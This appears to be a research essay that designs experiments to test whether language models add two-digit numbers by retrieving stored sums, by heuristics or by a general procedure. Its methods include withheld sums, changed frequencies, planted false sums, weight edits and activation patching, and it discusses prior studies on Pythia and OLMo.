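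| How the network adds | Right, of 300 scattered sums | Right, of 200 sums with 6 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored sums | About 15 | About 10 |
| Heuristics | 240–290 | 40–190 |
| Long addition with stored digit sums | About 294 | About 20 |
| Rotation, as on the helix | About 294 | About 196 |

The figures for stored sums assume that the network guesses among the 21 numbers within 10 of the correct answer. If it uses heuristics instead, the result depends on which rules remain. If those rules narrow 36 + 59 only to the odd numbers in a certain range of ten, the network has five candidates and gets about 40 of the 200 sums right. If it also has a rule for remainders after division by 5, which it can learn from sums like 31 + 54, only 95 is left.

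A network that does long addition with a memorised table of digit sums should fail on the second group, usually by getting the last digit wrong, because its table has no entry for 6 + 9. The second group therefore tests whether the network also retrieves the sums of single digits, rather than separating retrieval from computation in general.

Some withheld sums may be harder than others, so the researchers should train a second model and withhold different sums from it, for example 7 and 8 instead of 6 and 9. Only one of the two models will then have been trained on each of these sums, so comparing the models on the same sum controls for its difficulty.

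### Changing how often a sum appears

Researchers can change the frequency of a few sums without repeating the whole training run. Biderman and colleagues showed this with pronouns. They resumed training four Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from copies saved 21 billion tokens before the end of training. They used the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. This changed the last 7 percent of training. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also changed the last 21 percent.

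All four models then favoured stereotyped pronouns less often on a test that links pronouns to occupations, and the largest came to favour the opposite of the stereotype. They still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Because everything else stayed the same, the change in pronouns must have caused the difference.

We can do the same with the 300 scattered sums. In a copy of the model, 100 of them stay withheld for the last 7 percent of training, 100 appear 10 times each and 100 appear 1,000 times each. These are the predicted accuracies in percent:

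| How the network adds | Never seen | Seen 10 times | Seen 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored sums | 5 | 5–50 | 98 |
| Heuristics | 80–97 | Slightly higher | 98 |
| General procedure | 98 | 98 | 98 |

The range for stored sums after 10 appearances is wide because models forget much of what appears only a few times in training. When Bordt and Pawelczyk added benchmark questions with their answers to the training text, four copies of each raised the model's score by about one percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19.

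The extra copies should also affect related sums if the network uses heuristics. Training on 44 + 38 would strengthen a rule for last digits 4 and 8, which also applies to 54 + 28, whereas a separate stored answer for 44 + 38 would not help with that sum.

For sums that the model already answers correctly, we would have to measure confidence instead of accuracy. Using the sets of four sums from the analysis of operand frequency, we could make 24 + 7 and 26 + 9 more frequent and 24 + 9 and 26 + 7 less frequent by the same amount. Each operand would then appear as often as before, so any change in confidence would come from the frequency of the pairs or of their answers. We could use other sets to balance the answers.

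### Planting 36 + 59 = 97

In another copy, the researchers add the false sum 36 + 59 = 97 and repeat it until the model gives that answer. They can then test related sums:

| How the network adds | 59 + 36 | 46 + 29 | 36 + 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored sums | A guess, or 97 if entries ignore the order | A guess | 94 |
| Heuristics | Often 97 | 77 more often than before | 94, with less confidence |
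| Long addition with stored digit sums | 97 | 77 | 94 |
| Rotation | 95 | 75 | 94 |

The training data contain no other sum with 6 and 9 in the units column. A network that stores digit sums would therefore learn 6 + 9 = 17 from the false sum, and would answer 77 for 46 + 29. A network that adds by rotation could learn 97 only as an exception.

The false sum should be harder to learn if it is one of the scattered sums, such as 44 + 38 = 84. The training text contains nearly 200 other sums of numbers ending in 4 and 8, and all of their answers end in 2. A network that does long addition could therefore learn 84 only as an exception, whereas a network with a separate entry for each pair should learn it as easily as a true answer.

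We could measure this resistance with a method from Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment with invented facts. Every 1,000 training steps, a program checked the probability the model assigned to these facts and adjusted how often they would appear. We could count how many repetitions of a false sum the model needs before it assigns 84 a set probability, and compare that with the number it needs for a true sum that was previously withheld.

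However, an error that stays local is not evidence of a table. *Reason to Rote* trained a four-layer network on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, with random wrong answers to 5 percent of them. The network learned the wrong answers almost perfectly and still got nearly all new sums right. By step 4,000, it gave the correct first digit for nearly all the sums with wrong answers, although the training data never included their correct answers. It began to learn the wrong answers only after step 5,000.

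After training, the network still seemed to work out the correct answers before replacing them. Applying the unembedding step after layer 2 gave the correct first digit for about 50 percent of the sums with wrong answers, and the memorised digit for about 10 percent. After layer 3, the figures were about 0 and 100 percent. The first digit is easy to estimate from the first digits of the operands, so this doesn't show that the network had computed the whole sum.

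In our experiment, the whole answer is one token if the tokenizer keeps two-digit numbers together. Researchers could look for the correct sum of 36 + 59, which is 95, in the middle layers while the model answers 97. The training data never gives 95 as the answer to this problem, so if researchers found 95 there, a stored answer could not explain it.

A network can also fail to learn the planted errors. In *To grok or not to grok* (2023), small networks trained on modular addition with some wrong answers still gave the correct answers to some of the mislabelled examples, and did so more often with weight decay or similar measures against memorising. When most answers were wrong or the training set was very small, the networks memorised everything and failed on new pairs. The planted errors therefore have to be few compared with the true sums.

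### Editing a single sum

Editing the weights of a finished model would be quicker than planting the false sum in training. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced a method, ROME, that changes one stored fact at a time. Its edits work in one direction, so after an edit to "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", the reverse statement about the Space Needle needs its own edit. The paper did not investigate numerical knowledge. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that edits a single sum in a pretrained language model and tracks the consequences.

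Researchers have tracked the consequences of editing other facts. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) defines the ripple effect of an edit as all the facts that have to change with it. If an edit changes Messi's football club, for example, his league and country of residence may have to change too.

A false sum, by contrast, has consequences throughout arithmetic. If 36 + 59 were 97, then 36 + 58 would have to be 96, and counting down further would make 36 + 0 equal to 38. Changing one sum contradicts the rest of arithmetic, so the experiment can't test whether the model draws the right conclusions. It can only record which other answers change, and this would show which sums share parts of the network.

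We may be able to predict how an edit will spread before making it. According to *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024), an edit to one fact affects another more strongly if the gradients for the two facts point in similar directions, even if the facts have no logical connection. We could compare the gradient for 36 + 59 with those for the other 9,999 sums. If only the gradient for 59 + 36 were similar, the network would probably have a stored entry for the sum. If the gradients for all the sums with last digits 6 and 9 were similar, the network would probably have a shared part for those digits.

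The same paper describes edited models that gave the new answer to unrelated questions. One model edited to answer "Syria" also did so when asked about a language. An edited model might likewise answer 97 to everything. The researchers should therefore count an answer of 77 to 46 + 29 as a sign of a shared rule for last digits, but not an answer of 97.

### Changing partial results in a new sum

For the last part, the researchers return to the original model and use only the withheld sums that it answers correctly. If the model retrieves stored sums, it would answer about 15 of the 300 scattered sums correctly, too few to continue.

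Suppose the model correctly answers 44 + 38 = 82. The researchers find the parts of the network that seem to hold the last digit and the carry, using sums that contain neither 44 nor 38. They then replace the state of one of these parts with its state from 21 + 18 = 39, which ends in 9 and involves no carry.

| How the network adds | Only the last digit replaced | Only the carry replaced |
|---|---|---|
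| Long addition | 89 | 72 |
| Rough size and last digit | 79 | 82 |

In long addition, the tens digit stays at 8, so the first replacement gives 89. A network that combines the last digit with an estimate near 82 should prefer 79 to 89, because 79 is closer to 82. The helix should also give 79, because the number's position on the circle of a hundred stays near 82. Neither method uses a carry, so the second replacement should have no effect on them.

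The replacement has to come before the layers in which 82 becomes readable, or it may only alter a finished answer. The researchers should also write down their predictions before they see the results, because with several possible methods they could easily explain almost any number afterwards.

If one clearly separated part of the model holds the last digit, the answer should change as predicted in nearly all cases. If the model uses many overlapping heuristics, we would expect mixed results, like those Baeumel and colleagues got when they exchanged the neurons for one digit. As a control, we could run the same search for a meaningless variable.

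### Modular addition planted in OLMo's pretraining text

Huang and colleagues have already done a version of the first two parts. They trained OLMo models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of the Dolma corpus. They inserted examples of two invented tasks, one of them addition modulo 100, into this text.

To make sure the task was new, the researchers used words instead of numbers. They picked 100 random tokens from the vocabulary and assigned each a hidden value from 0 to 99. An example consisted of two of these tokens followed by the token for their sum. If "address" stood for 36 and "analyze" for 59, the third token was the one for 95. This gave 10,000 examples, and they withheld a random half for testing. Each inserted example replaced the first few tokens of a training passage.

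The frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch of text to one every ten batches. Over 50,000 batches, a model would see each of the 5,000 training pairs about 10,000 times at the highest frequency and about once at the lowest.

Larger models learned rarer tasks than smaller models could. On modular addition, grokking appeared only in the larger models that had seen the task often. Models that did well on the withheld pairs tended to represent the answers as waves, like the network Nanda and colleagues had studied.

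The timing of the examples mattered as well as their number. For the other task, saying which of two tokens had the smaller value, the researchers inserted the same total number of examples either evenly or in groups up to 100 batches apart. With larger gaps, the models learned the task less well. Training on ordinary text often disturbed the neurons that the task needed in the model with 20 million parameters, but hardly affected them in the model with a billion, so the larger model could retain what it had learned until the next group arrived. Huang and colleagues suggest that remembering individual examples for longer helps large models to find the general rule.

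This is the best evidence so far that a language model can learn a general way to add during pretraining. About half of the withheld pairs presumably appeared in reverse order in the training data, but that can't explain high accuracy on all of them.

The study doesn't show that models learn ordinary addition this way. At the highest frequency, the models saw each pair about as often as Nanda and colleagues' network did, whereas many sums in web text are rare. The tokens had no numerical meaning, so the models couldn't use what they had learned about numbers from dates, prices and lists. Modular sums also wrap around, unlike ordinary ones.

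Huang and colleagues also included ordinary sums of numbers below 100 for comparison. They used the infini-gram search engine to estimate a lower bound on how often these sums appear in Dolma, and tracked how well the models predicted the answers during training. But they treated the sums as a single task and did not compare rare pairs of numbers with common ones.

The researchers tested partial results only on the comparison task, where they found a single direction in the network that encodes a token's place in the hidden order. When they replaced its value, the answer changed as predicted in 96 percent of cases. For modular addition, they measured the waves but did not report replacing them. Replacing them would be an obvious next experiment, since the models and the withheld pairs already exist.

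### A toolkit for fabricated one-digit sums

The software by Marques and colleagues covers parts of the design on a much smaller scale. It fine-tunes existing models with 135 million to 1.5 billion parameters on the 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9. By default, it uses Pythia with 410 million parameters.

1. The model learns the correct answers to all 81 sums.
2. A copy learns one fixed wrong answer for each sum, chosen at random from 2 to 36.
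3. A copy of that model relearns the correct answers to 57 sums, and the software tests it on the other 24.
4. Further copies learn a new rule from the same 57 sums, such as adding 18 to every correct answer, and the software again tests them on the other 24.

One of the rules depends on the order of the operands. The model has to add 18 to the sum if the first number is at least as large as the second, and 9 otherwise, so 5 + 3 becomes 26 and 3 + 5 becomes 17. Each rule has a control with a similar range of answers but no pattern. If a model does much better on the 24 withheld sums with the rule than with the control, it must have learned something general.

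No study using the toolkit seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The manual contains an example report from a run on 4 October, which took 1 hour and 36 minutes on one modest graphics processor. The training loss fell almost to zero for both the correct and the fabricated answers, which shows only that the model could learn both.

Even clear results would be hard to interpret. The toolkit withholds sums only from fine-tuning, and Pythia almost certainly saw all 81 during pretraining. If the 24 withheld sums recover in the third step, the model may have relearned how to add, as the manual suggests, or it may have retained the answers it memorised in pretraining even while it was giving wrong ones. In addition, about 70 percent of the withheld sums with two different operands appear in reversed order among the 57 that are not withheld.

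The rule of adding 18 has a similar problem, because a model could look up 5 + 3 = 8 and then add 18. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that such rules rely on arithmetic the model already has. The rule that depends on order is a better test of whether a model can learn a new condition, but the model could still look up the ordinary sum first.

The results are also imprecise because only 24 sums are withheld. If a model gets 12 of them right, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 29 to 71 percent. And the toolkit falsifies all 81 sums at once, so it can't show whether falsifying just one would affect its neighbours.

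### Why fine-tuning is a poor substitute

The toolkit trains the model on each sum 200 times in quick succession, with no other text in between. In pretraining, a sum may appear once in millions of tokens, and the model may forget it before it appears again. Fine-tuning only on wrong answers also leaves out the correct sums that would normally counteract the error. A model could therefore learn 36 + 59 = 97 easily in fine-tuning but not in pretraining.

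Resuming from a checkpoint is a reasonable compromise for experiments that change how often sums appear or add false ones, because the training data still includes ordinary text and true sums. But once a model has been trained on 36 + 59 = 95, we can't establish that further training has erased it, so resuming can't replace withholding sums from the start.

### Cost

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, the size of Bordt and Pawelczyk's main experiment, would therefore take about 2 × 10²¹ operations, or about 1,300 hours on a graphics processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The two main models would take 2,600 hours, and each copy that repeats the last 7 percent of training would add about 90 hours. Many university groups could afford this. A model with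 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 380 times as many operations as one of the main models.

Several experiments can share one training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten in a single run, including studies of memorisation, benchmark contamination and planted triggers. The ten experiments together changed 1.8 percent of the training text and had little effect on the model's overall performance. They tested whether the experiments influenced one another by briefly continuing training from earlier checkpoints, and found hardly any influence.

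The withheld sums could be one experiment in such a run. But the false sums need a separate copy, because 36 + 59 = 97 could affect the answers to many of the other sums the researchers want to test.

### Interpolation from neighbouring sums

A network could get a withheld sum right by interpolating between stored neighbours. If it has stored 43 + 38 = 81 and 45 + 38 = 83, it can answer 44 + 38 correctly by taking the number halfway between 81 and 83. Correct answers to scattered withheld sums would therefore rule out a table that works only for the pairs it contains, but not a table combined with interpolation.

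We can test this by teaching a network two false sums, 43 + 38 = 83 and 45 + 38 = 85, and then asking it for 44 + 38. A network that interpolates between learned sums would answer 84. A network that adds the operands and has learned the two errors as exceptions should still answer 82. A network that uses heuristics would probably give a mixture of answers, with 84 becoming more likely.

Withholding a block of pairs, as Maltoni and Ferrara did, also makes interpolation harder, because the nearest stored sums are further away. But a model could fail on that block because its training data lacked some combinations of leading digits, so the false neighbours are a less ambiguous test.

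### Other models and larger numbers

A result for one model may not apply to another. Huang and colleagues found that model size and the frequency of a task together determined whether a model learned a general solution. Models trained from different random starting values can also learn different methods, so two models are too few to show what training usually produces.

Tokenization may matter just as much, so the experiment should include at least one tokenizer that keeps 36 together and one that splits it.

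The range of numbers tested also limits the conclusion. If the experiment showed that a model retrieves the answer to 36 + 59, we would learn little about how it adds 360,417 and 592,806, because a table of six-digit sums would not fit in the model. We would have to repeat the experiment with three- and four-digit numbers to find out where retrieval stops.

Finally, all of these tests concern answers without written working, and the model may add differently when it writes out its steps.
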